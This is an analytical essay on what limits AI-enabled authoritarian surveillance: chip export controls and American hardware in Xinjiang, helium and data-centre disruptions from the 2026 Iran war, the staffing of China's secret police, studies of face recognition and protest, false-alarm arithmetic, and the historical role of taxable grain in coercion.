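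Better software can make up for lost hardware too. If 15% of processors fail each year, programmers would need to get about 18% more work out of each remaining processor every year to keep the total amount of analysis constant. A ruler can also choose which places lose coverage, by moving cameras from quiet suburbs to the squares where people protest, so a network at 44% of its old size may retain much more than 44% of its value to the police.

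An export ban can be nearly useless against an established surveillance state but quite effective against a ruler who has yet to build one, because he has no existing stock to use and the ban blocks even his first purchase. It is effective only if no other country is willing to sell to him.

### American hardware in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of north-west China, has one of the world's most established systems of AI-enabled coercive control. The vocational school contract mentioned earlier is one of two case studies in *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a report that C4ADS published in May. Kondi looked for mentions of data centres in about 420,000 projects that the region's authorities had approved, then traced the companies building and running the facilities.

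The school, in Yanqi Hui Autonomous County, ordered its "Smart Campus" in October 2024 for 796,900 yuan, about $113,000. The plans include 15 face-recognition terminals from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision, five at the cafeteria and ten at building entrances. Each stores up to 50,000 faces and identifies a person in under 0.2 seconds. When a student breaks curfew, the system sends an alert with a photograph and the student's details.

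Ten desktop computers do further face-recognition work. The contract specifies that each has an Intel Core i5 processor and an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4060 Ti, a graphics card of the kind people buy to play video games. For the platform that reports on students entering and leaving their dormitory, the buyer could choose between two such cards, one from Nvidia and AMD's Radeon RX 7600.

The RTX 4060 Ti fell below the thresholds in the American export rules in force when the school placed its order. The main test multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 or more brought the chip under control. Nvidia's A100 scores about 5,000. The RTX 4060 Ti can perform roughly 176 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 1,400. Stricter limits applied to some data-centre chips, but those started at 1,600.

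The school does not need a faster card. At ten billion operations per face, this one could in theory process more than 17,000 faces a second. Even at a twentieth of that rate, it could process a day's scans, ten for each of 3,000 students, in about 35 seconds.

Kondi warns readers not to extrapolate from two cases. The documents also list only what a buyer asked for, which is weaker evidence than an inspection of what the school installed. But the American brands are not unique to one school. Intel processors appear across data-centre projects in the region, and buyers for other projects ask for equipment from Dell, HP, Microsoft or Cisco.

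These purchases seem odd because Xi Jinping has been pressing for technological self-sufficiency since 2013. Some of the contracts Kondi reviewed require Chinese products, such as the Kylin operating system in place of Windows, and many favor suppliers such as Huawei or Inspur. Buyers still want compatibility with Western equipment, and Kondi suggests they may need to connect new machines to old ones or follow the standards that most of the world uses. They may also expect American rules to loosen, or expect to get controlled chips through smugglers. None of these reasons means that the surveillance would stop without American parts. The need to connect to old machines suggests a dependence that will fade as those machines wear out.

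### What controls on frontier chips can reach

American chip controls target the hardware for training and running the most capable AI models. They were never likely to stop a school from using face recognition on its students. Officials would have had to lower the main threshold by more than two thirds to cover the RTX 4060 Ti, and the controls would then have applied to a large part of the world market in gaming computers. Chinese factories can also make chips good enough for face matching, so a wider ban might mostly have led buyers to switch to Chinese chips.

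The controls matter more where police want software to interpret a scene. Using a multimodal model to analyse one picture from each of 700 million cameras every ten seconds would take about 1.8 million A100s, according to the estimate in the previous section. A Bloomberg analysis that Kondi cites found that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia AI chips in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai while those chips were under export control. If each did the work of one A100, together they could process a picture from every camera in the country about once every two and a half minutes. Most would presumably be used for something else, though, and the companies may not have obtained the chips they planned to install.

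Still, the number weakens the hope that chip controls will prevent AI surveillance. If simple detectors passed only 1% of the footage to the large model, the ten-second version would need about 18,000 A100s, less than a sixth of the planned purchase. Controls on frontier chips may delay systems that need larger models, but they do nothing to limit recognition and tracking, which authorities in Xinjiang have already used to send people to detention camps.

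Kondi recommends export controls on buyers as well as on chips. Her second case study is China Telecom Xinjiang, which runs at least four data centres in the region and has contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that several governments have sanctioned. Its parent company is on an American list that bans Americans from trading its shares but does not stop anyone from selling it servers. Kondi would put the parent and its subsidiaries on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so that American exporters would need a licence to supply them. She would also require checks on where sensitive equipment ends up after delivery.

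Licensing might work reasonably well for a state telecom company that buys servers by the rack, but it seems less likely to work for a school that needs ten desktop computers, because anyone could buy those in a shop and resell them. Kondi herself says it is extraordinarily difficult to ensure that a chip stays with its declared buyer.

### The 2026 Iran war as a test: helium

The war that began with American and Israeli attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026 interrupted several of these supplies at once. Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the industrial complex where Qatar produces its helium, and within days the state company QatarEnergy halted production. This took about 30% of the world's helium supply off the market.

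East Asian chipmakers were badly placed because they relied heavily on Qatar. South Korea had bought 64.7% of its imported helium there in 2025. Taiwan's chipmakers had bought nearly 88% of their rare gases there, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already caused a shortage of helium and neon in 2022, after which South Korea set out to diversify its supply. Taiwan still became more dependent on a single source, which supports Farrell and Newman's pessimism about networks becoming more even over time.

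Helium reserves gave chipmakers some time. SK hynix said in March that it had enough helium in stock and had diversified its suppliers, and TSMC said it did not expect a notable impact. Both companies had customers and investors to reassure, and neither statement included how many days the company's stock would last. A hypothetical plant with 60 days' worth of helium in storage could run for 93 days if it lost 64.7% of its deliveries, or 68 days if it lost 88%.

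By the end of March, the helium shortage was already affecting production at some companies. Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) quotes the China sales head of VAT, a Swiss maker of chip-equipment components, who said at a trade fair that his company was among them. A consultant at the same fair said that firms had few immediate options except to slow output and put critical products first.

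By mid-July, the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chipmakers there had replaced one dominant supplier with another, at least for the time being. Two weeks later, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) discussed the risk of depending too heavily on American gas.

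China banned helium exports on 10 July, as fighting resumed. It imports around 85% or more of its helium, and in recent years more than half of those imports came from Qatar. It had helium to export because Chinese companies had been buying Russian helium and reselling some of it, including to Europe, according to Reuters' *China temporarily bans helium exports as US-Iran tensions flare again* (2026). A Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China to adjust export controls on helium based on supply-demand changes* (2026) said the aim was to protect domestic supply.

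The effects on surveillance were indirect. A chip already inside a camera needs no more helium. Hard drives depend on helium more directly, since most models of 10 terabytes or more are filled with it so that the disks spin with less drag. On the earlier estimate, China's cameras would need about 4.5 million large replacement drives a year. If those ran short, an operator could buy two or three smaller air-filled drives for each large one, or keep footage for two weeks instead of four.

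### The strait and the data centres

Before the war, the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, carried a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas shipments. Qatar's helium exports also passed through it. Iran declared the strait closed to hostile shipping when the war began. Cargoes from Qatar and other Gulf producers started moving again in June after an agreement between Washington and Tehran, as World Oil reported in *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026). By then the disruption had lasted more than 100 days.

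The reopening didn't last. Naval data in Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) show about 32 crossings a day with American assistance in late November, against an average of 138 vessels a day in 2025. Attackers had hit 17 tankers since the start of that month. The two traffic figures cover slightly different things, but that difference is far too small to explain the drop. A factory with enough stock for a three-month closure might still run out if a second closure began before it had refilled its tanks. The closure also delayed some data-centre construction in the Gulf.

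In March, Iranian drones also hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centres that are meant to fail independently. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, and the whole AWS region there became unavailable.

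By September AWS could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three Emirati zones, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customer data is permanently gone. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere after the first strike, on AWS's advice. The company was replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

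The strikes hit commercial data centres, and the known disruption was to business customers, including some banks. The strikes show that data centres are physically exposed, but they are not evidence of a surveillance state failing, and nobody has reported that any police force lost its cameras.

The damage to AWS's data centres shows a weakness that a police data centre would share. AWS said that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Engineers who keep copies in two places usually assume that the two sites will fail independently. If each site has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing both would then be one in ten thousand. But an enemy with drones chooses his targets, so once he has hit one site, the other is in much more danger.

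Such an attack also works much faster than an embargo. It could destroy half of a ruler's servers in one night, whereas a complete ban on replacements would take more than four years to halve them if 15% failed each year. If a ban is also in force, he can't replace the servers he lost in the attack.

The defences against strikes are expensive but conventional. The Emirates are considering whether to spread a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country instead of building it on one site in Abu Dhabi, according to the business publication EnterpriseAM. Security analysts also described defences to the publication such as nets, jamming equipment and even underground construction. A surveillance system that runs on small machines, as the one in Yanqi does, is far cheaper to spread out, and no single strike would destroy much of it. A system built around large models would be harder to spread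 out, since it needs its best processors in a few big buildings with plenty of electricity and cooling.

EnterpriseAM reported in October that work was generally continuing on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf, although several developers' boards had become more cautious about new commitments.

### Whose coercion?

A foreign supplier that can cut off a government can coerce it, but may do so for purposes that have nothing to do with how that government treats its people. The supplier is therefore not necessarily an outside check on a ruler. Farrell and Newman's subject is coercion between states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, without specifying what the bargain is about.

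Iran used the strait this way. In August its Revolutionary Guards said they had agreed with Oman on how to share the waterway and its revenues, but that it would stay closed unless the United States accepted their conditions (Ehab and Choukeir, 2026, *Iran and Oman reach accord on Strait of Hormuz, Revolutionary Guards say*). A spokesman for the Guards later warned that any vessel trying to pass without coordination "will certainly encounter an incident" (International Business Times, *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*). Here an authoritarian government controlled the chokepoint, and many of those harmed were importers with no part in the war. The UN's trade and development body expected the most vulnerable economies to have the longest and costliest recovery (Arab News, 2026, *Strait of Hormuz reopens*).

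Human rights are among the stated grounds for some chip controls, which gives some support to the argument that these controls are different because their purpose is better. People in Xinjiang might well prefer a self-interested restriction to none. But a supplier that uses access as a bargaining tool must also be willing to grant it. In July 2026 the American government announced rules that let G42, an Emirati AI company, obtain advanced chips without an export licence. The Emirates are a monarchy without competitive national elections, and they got this access because the United States values them as a partner.

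A supplier's leverage also tends to weaken with use. Each threat gives the target another reason to pay for substitutes that would otherwise be too expensive or not good enough, as China has been doing with processors. The supplier does best to save the threat for when it matters most, but until then the ruler can buy equipment that will keep working for years after the supplier stops selling.

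## The people who watch and enforce

A camera keeps working after its maker stops supplying the ruler, but police officers need wages every month and food every day, and they can refuse an order.

A ruler also has to trust his enforcers, because he can't see most of what they do. An officer can take a bribe, warn a cousin before a raid, or invent a plot because his superiors reward him for finding them. Each extra watcher also has to be paid and supervised. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, adds that a large bureaucracy of human watchers may itself threaten a dictator, and that this is one reason few dictatorships now build one.

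AI takes over only part of the enforcers' work. Suppose a woman is planning an illegal march. Software can recognise her face and read her messages for signs of what she intends, at very little cost, and it can flag her to the police. If the police decide to act, officers still have to find her, arrest her, question her and guard her cell, unless machines one day make arrests too.

### The Stasi and China's secret police

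East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, also relied on people to watch the population. It employed 91,000 full-time officers, about 0.6% of the population, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). Historians usually put the number of its informers in 1989 at around 180,000, a little over 1%. Roughly one resident in 60 was an officer or informer.

China has far fewer secret police relative to its population than East Germany had. The political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that 60,000 to 100,000 officers do domestic political policing, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 165. Pei started from a few local forces, such as Puyang's, where 40 officers (2.4% of the police) did this work in 1993. He then assumed that 3 to 5% of China's roughly 2 million police do it nationally. The estimate could be well off, and it leaves out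 the Ministry of State Security, which has a smaller role in domestic spying. But the gap is probably too wide for these problems to explain. Pei points out that China's force would look small even if only half of the Stasi's employees had spied on East Germans.

China's secret police was just as thinly spread seventy years ago, when it had no cameras or databases, which suggests that cameras don't explain why it is so small today. Pei also reports that China had about 40,000 political police in the early 1950s, when the population was around 580 million. That is one officer for every 14,500 people, which is within his range for today.

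China's secret police can stay small because other people do most of the watching. Secret police units direct ordinary police stations, which keep track of people on local blacklists. Universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies watch their own members. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei puts the number of general informants at 9.8 to 15.4 million, or 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, which is close to the Stasi's share. The police also recruit their own informers. In 2005 the secret police in one district of the oil city of Daqing signed up 225 agents and 573 "information liaison" people.

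Most general informants probably do much less than a Stasi informer did. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, an interview by Cheung (2024), Pei explained that only about 3% of what these informants report concerns known dissidents, banned religious groups and the like. The rest is about general goings-on in society, but it can still warn officials of trouble.

Most of these informants receive no pay, but the Communist Party can reward them through its control over many jobs and opportunities, and it can punish people who refuse to help. Pei therefore thinks a government that imports Chinese cameras will see more than before but won't get China's level of control, because it can't import the party. He also expects informants to want more money if the economy does badly.

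An informer can report what a colleague said at lunch, which cameras and phone tracking often miss. Pei notes that people can also defeat these tools by wearing a mask or wrapping their phone in aluminium foil. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities sometimes assign a team of five to watch a single person, but they can't do this for many people. Pei estimates that two main blacklists cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. If all 2 million police did nothing but this, they could watch 400,000 people, or 3 to 5% of those on the lists.

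Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if another 1% of the population turned to protest. An economic slump could cause that much protest while leaving less money to deal with it, since local governments pay about 85% of the cost of domestic security. They have to clean and repair the cameras and pay the "grid attendants", who each patrol an area of about 1,000 people. Covering the whole country at that ratio takes 1.4 million attendants.

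Pei may underestimate the technology. His main sources are local government yearbooks and gazettes, in which officials boast about recruiting informants but reveal little about software. He acknowledges that outsiders know what hardware China has bought but little about how it works in practice. Some of his local figures are also decades old, and language models can now do much of the reading that once required a clerk.

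### Face recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure what AI adds to human enforcement. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They compared these with nearly 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 that public security bodies had awarded to makers of face-recognition AI.

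Police bought more of this AI after unrest. When a prefecture (the level of government between county and province) had one standard deviation more unrest in a quarter, police purchases there were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate using only the unrest they could predict from local weather at times when people were also protesting elsewhere. This gave larger estimates of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, but the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 random splits was 0.24.

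It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later protests, because the places that buy the most AI tend to be the places with the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by asking whether weather that usually favours protest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. Their main estimate was

$$\text{effect of favourable weather on unrest} = 0.92 - 0.23 \times A$$

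where $A$ is how far the local police's stock of AI is above the average, in standard deviations. With an average stock, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the weather for protest goes with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. With a stock one standard deviation above average, the figure is 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was at least twice as large where police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the AI. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

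Competent local governments might both buy more technology and have fewer protests, which would produce the same pattern. This explanation is less likely because AI bought by hospitals, banks and schools did not clearly weaken the effect of the weather. The estimate of 0.23 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.45, so the true effect could be negligible or about twice as large. The contracts also record what police bought, which may differ from what they used. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

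They also found that police forces hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This fits the idea that software replaces some patrols but people must still read its output. The finding covers only recruits, and a force that hires less still has its existing officers for years. In Emerson's terms, the ruler may come to depend on fewer people, each harder to replace.

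### More money for police, less for welfare

Surveillance can raise the cost of policing even if it saves on patrols, because officers have to respond to the alerts. Xu studied an earlier Chinese system, the Golden Shield Project, which linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a petitioner on the blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

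In Xu's theory, a ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people with ordinary complaints has to keep the public as a whole fairly content, for example with clinics and support for farmers. The committed opponents will still hate him, but fewer people will join them. Once surveillance identifies them, arresting them costs less than pleasing everybody. Xu therefore predicted that surveillance would increase targeted repression and reduce spending on public goods.

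About 40 prefectures had completed the databases and scanners by 2005, and about 280 others finished later. Xu compared how county budgets in the two groups changed between 1994 and 2007. Public security spending rose 11.6% more in the counties that had the system. A different model, which controls for each county's spending the year before, gave 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Neither figure includes most of the cost of the system itself, because the central government paid for that.

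Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere. Agricultural spending grew by about 10 million yuan less, and security spending by 29 million yuan more. There was no clear effect on education spending. Xu argues that counties were not simply shifting money from welfare and agriculture to security, because the combined shortfall was larger than the extra security spending.

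These results cover only two years after the system was finished, and the gap in security spending opened mainly in 2007. They also predate face recognition. For later years, Xu studied a project that installed street cameras in 660 counties in three waves, completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Each of these counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others did. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. That is only about 60 more people a year across all 660 counties, although the human rights groups that compiled the lists of prisoners must have missed many cases. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

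If Xu is right, better surveillance weakens the public's position because the ruler has less reason to keep ordinary people content. He still relies on his enforcers to stop the people he no longer tries to win over, and he pays them more.

### The cost of false alarms

The ticket alerts worked because the police already had a list of names. Finding opponents who are not on any list is much harder, and even if detection is cheap, it can create a lot of expensive follow-up work.

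Suppose a country of 50 million people contains 1,000 people who are organising protests. Its police have software that flags 90% of organisers and, by mistake, 0.5% of everyone else. The number of people it flags is

$$0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.005 \times 49{,}999{,}000 \approx 250{,}900$$

Only 900 of the roughly 251,000 people to be checked are organisers, or one in 279. If an officer spends ten hours on each person, the checks take about 2.5 million hours, or about 1,400 officer-years at 1,800 working hours a year.

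A large police force could carry out these checks once. With as many police per head as China has, the country would have about 71,000 officers, and the checks would take 2% of their working year. At Pei's ratio, it would have only 2,200 to 3,600 secret police, and the checks would take between two fifths and two thirds of their year. If the software ran every week and flagged different innocent people each time, the checks would occupy the entire police force. If it kept flagging the same people, officers could clear them once and ignore them afterwards.

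The police can reduce the workload by making the software flag only the most suspicious people, but then they miss more organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. The table shows how it might work in the same country, using illustrative error rates.

| Alarm threshold | Organisers flagged | Other people flagged | Organisers missed | Officer-years of checks |
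|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 980 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 5,600 |
| Medium | 900 | 250,000 | 100 | 1,400 |
| High | 600 | 25,000 | 400 | 140 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This seems too strong, because a more accurate test would change that arithmetic a lot. Suppose a second program checks the 250,900 people, keeps 90% of the organisers and wrongly keeps 1% of the others. That leaves 810 organisers and 2,500 other people, and officers could check them in about 18 officer-years. But the second program needs different information from the first. If both read the same messages, both may flag a man who merely likes dissident poetry.

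The argument about where the data comes from is more convincing. People who know what the software looks for change their slang, leave their phones at home or talk in person. Local officials hide alerts when their superiors want calm, and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. The government may therefore have no reliable record of who was an organiser, and without one it can't measure the software's error rates or find the best threshold.

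Police could also skip the checks and punish everyone the software flags. During the pandemic, authorities in China used a colour-coded health app to control who could travel or leave home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Restricting people this way takes hardly any officer time. But a government that restricted all 250,900 people in the example would give 250,000 innocent people, and probably their families, a new reason to dislike it.

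### Fear and accuracy

A government may not need to catch many organisers if people believe it will. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching them. They accept that the bluff makes people censor themselves well beyond what the state can monitor.

The example above makes the case for fear stronger than they suggest. Almost everyone the software flags is innocent, but an organiser still has a 90% chance of being flagged, against 0.5% for anyone else. A person deciding whether to organise a protest cares about her own risk, and the number of innocent people flagged reduces that risk only if the police have too little time to check everyone. If officers get to only one in ten of the flagged people, her chance of a visit falls to 9%, but she probably doesn't know that.

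There is some evidence that fear of surveillance deters political participation. Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022) summarizes a talk by Xu that reported experiments in which both digital and human surveillance had this effect. A national survey and a comparison based on the 2015 Tianjin explosion supported the result.

Surveillance's effect on behaviour may not last. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely, but that they get used to it and revise their view of the risks. A ruler can remind them of those risks with a few well-publicised arrests, which require some officers but far fewer than checking every alarm would.

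Fear deters people less once a protest has started, because they can see that others have taken part and gone home safely. Pei told Cheung that the 2022 protests against China's lockdowns caught the government by surprise partly because they began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. He thinks people elsewhere will copy a protest if the government doesn't crack down within 24 hours.

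### Iran in January 2026

Iran had invested heavily in surveillance before the 2022 protests, its largest since 1979. Local resellers had supplied Chinese-made cameras, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes city systems that can match faces across different times and places. After the protests, the authorities used street cameras with AI to find women who broke the dress code. UN investigators reported in 2025 that the authorities had also used drones for this. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that many women kept defying the code.

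The new protests began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran's Grand Bazaar closed their shops after the currency collapsed. Others soon joined them. Amnesty International also describes severe water shortages and power cuts that closed schools and businesses during 2025. The protests reached all 31 provinces, and the protesters' demands grew to include an end to the Islamic Republic.

Amnesty International verified videos and collected witness accounts of what followed. Security forces in the streets and on rooftops repeatedly fired rifles and shotguns at protesters, often aiming at their heads and torsos. These forces included the Revolutionary Guards and their Basij battalions, the police, and plainclothes agents. Most of the killing took place on 8 and 9 January. Armed patrols then enforced a night curfew in major cities, and security forces seized people in their homes, at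 workplaces, at checkpoints and in hospitals. State-affiliated media reported thousands of arrests, while independent reports suggested tens of thousands.

The number of dead is disputed. Iran's Supreme Council of National Security gave a figure of 3,117 on 21 January. On 16 January the UN special rapporteur on Iran, Mai Sato, had said that at least 5,000 people were dead and that the toll might be as high as 20,000, according to medical sources. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it may have exceeded 30,000. Outsiders could not check any of these totals at the time, because the authorities had cut communications and had a record of punishing families who spoke out.

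Cameras clearly did not prevent the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the government survived through extreme violence, not technology. That is probably right about 8 and 9 January, when the government needed thousands of armed men to obey orders to shoot. It is less certain for the weeks that followed. The Lowy Institute explains how police can combine network records with camera footage to arrest people long after a protest ends. Amnesty International describes the arrests but doesn't explain how security forces chose whom to seize, so cameras may have played a large part or hardly any.

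On 8 January the authorities also shut down the internet and telecommunications. Amnesty International says they did it to hide their crimes. The state probably lost information too, though this is an inference. People who are offline don't post plans or send messages that the police can read, and their apps stop sending their location. The loss may have been limited, because cameras on separate cables could keep working, and phone masts can register nearby phones even when calls and data are blocked. The Lowy Institute describes Iranian tools for slowing or blocking particular services while the rest of the network stays up, which would have preserved more of this information. The authorities cut off almost everyone anyway, which suggests that they cared more about keeping people from organising and from showing the world what was happening than about what they could learn by listening.

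The economic crisis gave the security forces far more people to suppress. It presumably also reduced what their wages could buy, but there is no sign that this stopped them from shooting. In Bellin's African cases, long fiscal crises had worn armies down, whereas in Iran the worst of the killing came less than two weeks after the shopkeepers closed their shops.

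## How dependence on farmers has shaped coercion

Soldiers and police eat food that other people grow, and in most places until the last two centuries, the growers were also most of the population. Rulers could not keep an army without the farmers' output. This gave some farmers a strong bargaining position, but others suffered serfdom or starvation under rulers who badly needed their grain. Much depended on how easily the ruler could take the crop and whether the farmers could leave.

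### Why grain is easy to take

In *Against the Grain*, the political scientist James Scott argued that only cereals have all the qualities an official collecting food as tax in an early state would want: they are "visible, divisible, assessable, storable, transportable" (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, 2019).

Wheat is easy for an official to tax. It grows above ground, so he can see who has planted it and guess the yield from the size of the field. It all ripens at roughly the same time, so he can arrive with soldiers that week and take the whole crop. If he comes a month later, the grain will still be in the barn, because the family has to live on it until the next harvest. Grain is also easier to divide than livestock, so he can take an exact share, such as a fifth. It will still feed a garrison months later and many miles away.

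Cassava is much harder to seize than grain. It is a perennial plant with starchy roots that a family can dig up at any time of year, so the whole crop is never in one place. The roots rot soon after harvest. They are also about 70% water, so a tonne contains about 300 kilograms of dry food, compared with roughly 870 in a tonne of grain. Moving the same amount of food therefore takes nearly three times as many carts.

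People have used these differences to avoid the state. Reason's *Statist Just-So Stories* recounts Scott's earlier work on Southeast Asia, where people escaping state authority favoured root crops because they could leave them hidden in the ground until it was safe to dig. Harvesting at different times can also protect farmers. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) links differences in growing season to weaker central government and greater difficulty in collecting taxes. If one valley harvests in May and the next in August, a tax official has to make two trips or keep staff in both.

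### Does grain explain the first states?

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that early states led to food surpluses, rather than the reverse. Since Adam Smith, scholars have usually held that these states arose because farmers produced more food than they needed, and the extra fed rulers, soldiers and clerks.

Suppose each family in a grain-growing village produces ten sacks a year and needs all ten to live. The village has no surplus, but a collector can still take one sack in ten. Families go short and the population shrinks, leaving more land for each remaining family, so output per family rises. The population stops shrinking when each family produces a little over eleven sacks, enough to hand over a tenth and keep ten. The collector's demands have created a surplus. A cassava village might have plenty to spare, but a distant ruler could take very little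 of it.

Stored grain attracts bandits as well as tax collectors. In Mayshar, Moav and Pascali's formal model, a selfish elite keeps bandits away so that it can tax the grain itself, and farmers end up better off than without a state. The ruler's need for the harvest therefore protects the people who grow it. But the model assumes that the elite sticks to its announced tax rate and that farmers can grow roots instead, which nobody can tax or loot. Farmers in the model choose grain only where it yields enough extra to make up for the tax, so a state can exist only in such places.

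To test the idea, Mayshar and colleagues used George Murdock's *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of 1,267 mostly pre-industrial societies. Each society is scored on a five-level scale, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that relied on cereals scored 0.70 levels higher than others. But states might push farmers to grow cereals, which would produce the same pattern. A second estimate therefore used only the variation in crop choice predicted by how many more calories cereals would yield than roots or tubers in each place's climate. In that estimate, the difference was more than one level, about the step from a tribe to a small chiefdom. Land productivity made no clear difference once the calculation accounted for cereals. Only 56 societies had usable tax data, and among these, the ones that grew cereals had a tax burden about one point higher on a scale from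 zero to two.

Mayshar and colleagues also used the exchange of crops after Columbus's voyages as a natural experiment. Maize, potatoes and cassava reached the Old World, while wheat and rice reached the Americas, which changed the yield advantage of cereals over roots in most countries. Across the territories of 151 modern countries between 1000 and 1950, government became more complex where that advantage had grown more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the advantage raised the score for government complexity by 0.19 on a scale from zero to one.

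The timing does not fit this explanation well. Most of the change came in the sixteenth century, but according to the same paper, farmers in Europe and Africa took up the American crops only in the seventeenth. Colonisation also began in the sixteenth century and could have caused some of the change. When Mayshar and colleagues left out colonies, the effect shrank by about a third but remained. The main result also held when they dropped the years from 1500 to 1750.

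Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) checked the results from the *Ethnographic Atlas* in a replication also titled *The Origin of the State*. They reproduced the main table almost exactly, then tried other reasonable analyses. When they capped the most extreme 3% of values for the advantage of cereals, the main estimate fell by half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Among farming societies, those that relied more on farming had more levels of authority, whether they grew cereals or roots. In some versions of the analysis, land productivity mattered but cereals did not. They did not re-examine the evidence from the crop exchange or from ancient cities.

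A different method gives the theory some support. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages to estimate whether farming practices or states tended to come first. Grain growing most likely came before states, and it predicted later taxation. Irrigation and other intensive farming were as likely to result from state formation as to cause it. *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, their article for general readers, adds that societies tended to lose crops such as roots and vegetables as states formed, as one would expect if rulers favoured crops they could tax. Opie and Atkinson warn that their conclusions depend on their model's assumptions and that some samples are small.

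The evidence that grain made taxation easier is stronger than the evidence that grain alone explains the rise of states. Most of this evidence is about layers of government, which are a poor measure of coercion because a society can have many officials and still treat its farmers mildly.

### Farmers who could leave

A farmer who can move away has some protection even if his crop is easy to seize. *The Origins of States* describes research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who compared the farming potential of each piece of land with the average for the land around it. The difference is very large in the Nile valley and small in the American Midwest. A Nile valley farmer who resented his taxes faced desert on both sides, whereas in the Midwest he could have moved to land about as good as his own. States were more likely to form where good land had poor land around it.

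This fits Emerson's rule that dependence falls when alternatives become available, which gives a ruler a reason to take those alternatives away. Scott suggests that the walls of early cities may have kept taxpayers in as well as invaders out, according to an LSE review of his book (2017). Many people fled anyway, and lived by raiding states or trading with them. *Is Government a Protection Racket?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, explains that in Scott's account this flight was one reason particular early states were so fragile. When rulers took too much, farmers deserted constantly and sometimes revolted.

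How rulers raised their income also seems to have affected how much power they shared. Independent Media Institute's *Scale Raises the Ceiling* (2026) summarises a study of 31 premodern societies in which population size was only weakly connected with the concentration of power, and the source of revenue mattered more. The study contrasts broad taxes on the population with income that a few people can monopolise, such as mines, long-distance trade and forced labour. Farming can provide either kind of income, because a ruler can tax free farmers or use captives to grow grain.

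### Free land and serfdom

In thinly populated countries, land is plentiful and workers are scarce. The economist Evsey Domar argued that this could lead to workers losing their freedom, even though scarcity might be expected to help them.

Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, starts with a country where anyone can have good land. Suppose a family there can produce ten sacks of grain a year and needs five to live. A landowner who wants to hire the family has to offer about ten sacks, because they could earn that on their own farm, so he makes no profit. If the government gave all the land to nobles, the nobles would still compete for workers and bid wages up towards ten sacks. The nobles can take the other five sacks only if the government also stops the peasants from moving. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but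 not all three.

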